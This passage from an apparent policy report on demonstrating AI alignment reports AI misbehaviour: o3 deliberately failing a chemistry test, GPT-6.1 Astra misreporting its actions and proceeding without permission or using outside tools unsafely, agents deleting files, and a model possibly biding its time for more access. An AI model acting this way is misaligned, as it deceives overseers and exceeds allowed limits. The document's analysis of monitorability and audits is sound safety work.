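Astra's good scores are still hard to use as a demonstration of alignment. Apollo caught o3 deliberately failing its chemistry test only because the model's written reasoning revealed it, and Astra's might not. A clean record from Astra is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from Sol would have been, even though Astra probably behaves better. OpenAI similarly concludes that researchers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

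Scrubbers and exhaust catalysts got better as firms spent money on them. OpenAI, by contrast, has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's proposals. If that holds, a demonstration that worked on this year's model could fail on next year's, and a developer would have to keep proving that the method still works as well as that the model is aligned.

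Design choices may make a model's reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which is more efficient than the usual architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

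In the search for a demonstration of alignment, a legal rule might do the most good by requiring developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Developers can choose architectures and training methods that do this, but with some loss of performance that none wants to accept alone. A regulator could measure this form of the under-investment problem. The mandate would depend both on keeping the reasoning readable, which is largely engineering, and on showing that it faithfully reports what the model is doing, which needs new science.

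### Tests built from real failures

Engineers trust an exhaust test because they can measure the same car again on the road. Similar checks have begun for AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a new model designed for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured, and says the company paused access to the model. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and shorter tests do not give it those opportunities.

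OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to do better on them. It reports that this improvement led to safer behaviour once the model was back in real use. This is the only candidate in which a developer changed a model to satisfy a test and then saw the benefit outside the test. For careless or overeager behaviour it is close to a working prototype, and scaling it up means collecting more incidents and writing more tests. Anthropic has done some of this too, adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its audit, but it acknowledges that the audit still has limits.

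The method works only for failures that have already happened and been noticed. A developer learns that an agent deletes files without permission when a user complains or the deletions appear in a log. Like staged release, the method would not detect a model that was waiting for more access before misbehaving. The failures in OpenAI's internal trial got past tests that the company had thought adequate, so a developer using this method under a mandate would have had to certify the model before knowing what to test for.

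#### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

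This is good evidence that alignment tests can fail a model and that a company will sometimes act on the result. It is much weaker evidence about what a pass means. Testers can compare a model's account of its actions with the log to catch it lying, but the log doesn't record the model's aims. Testers also can't tell from one failed model how many misaligned models would pass.

According to Jain, OpenAI hopes to build later versions of GPT-6 by putting the same underlying model through more reinforcement learning. If one of those versions passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, the company may have corrected the fault, or it may have trained the model to pass. The auditing exercises suggest a way to tell which. Investigators who did not know the original's fault could examine both versions and see whether they still found it in the new one. Developers could do this with present methods, and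 it would give them the natural reference cases that AuditBench lacks.

#### What OpenAI would ask developers to show

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits of ability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could change as safeguards improve. The proposal resembles affirmative safety in form, although InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce it or what role governments would play.

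OpenAI suggests that the first threshold be whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does, rather than proof of alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people understand, so in their view proof of alignment would not be enough by itself.

They chose something that developers can at least measure, but the measurements are immature. OpenAI proposes to decide when a model has reached a threshold by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.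 Three months earlier, monitorability had declined in OpenAI's latest flagship model.
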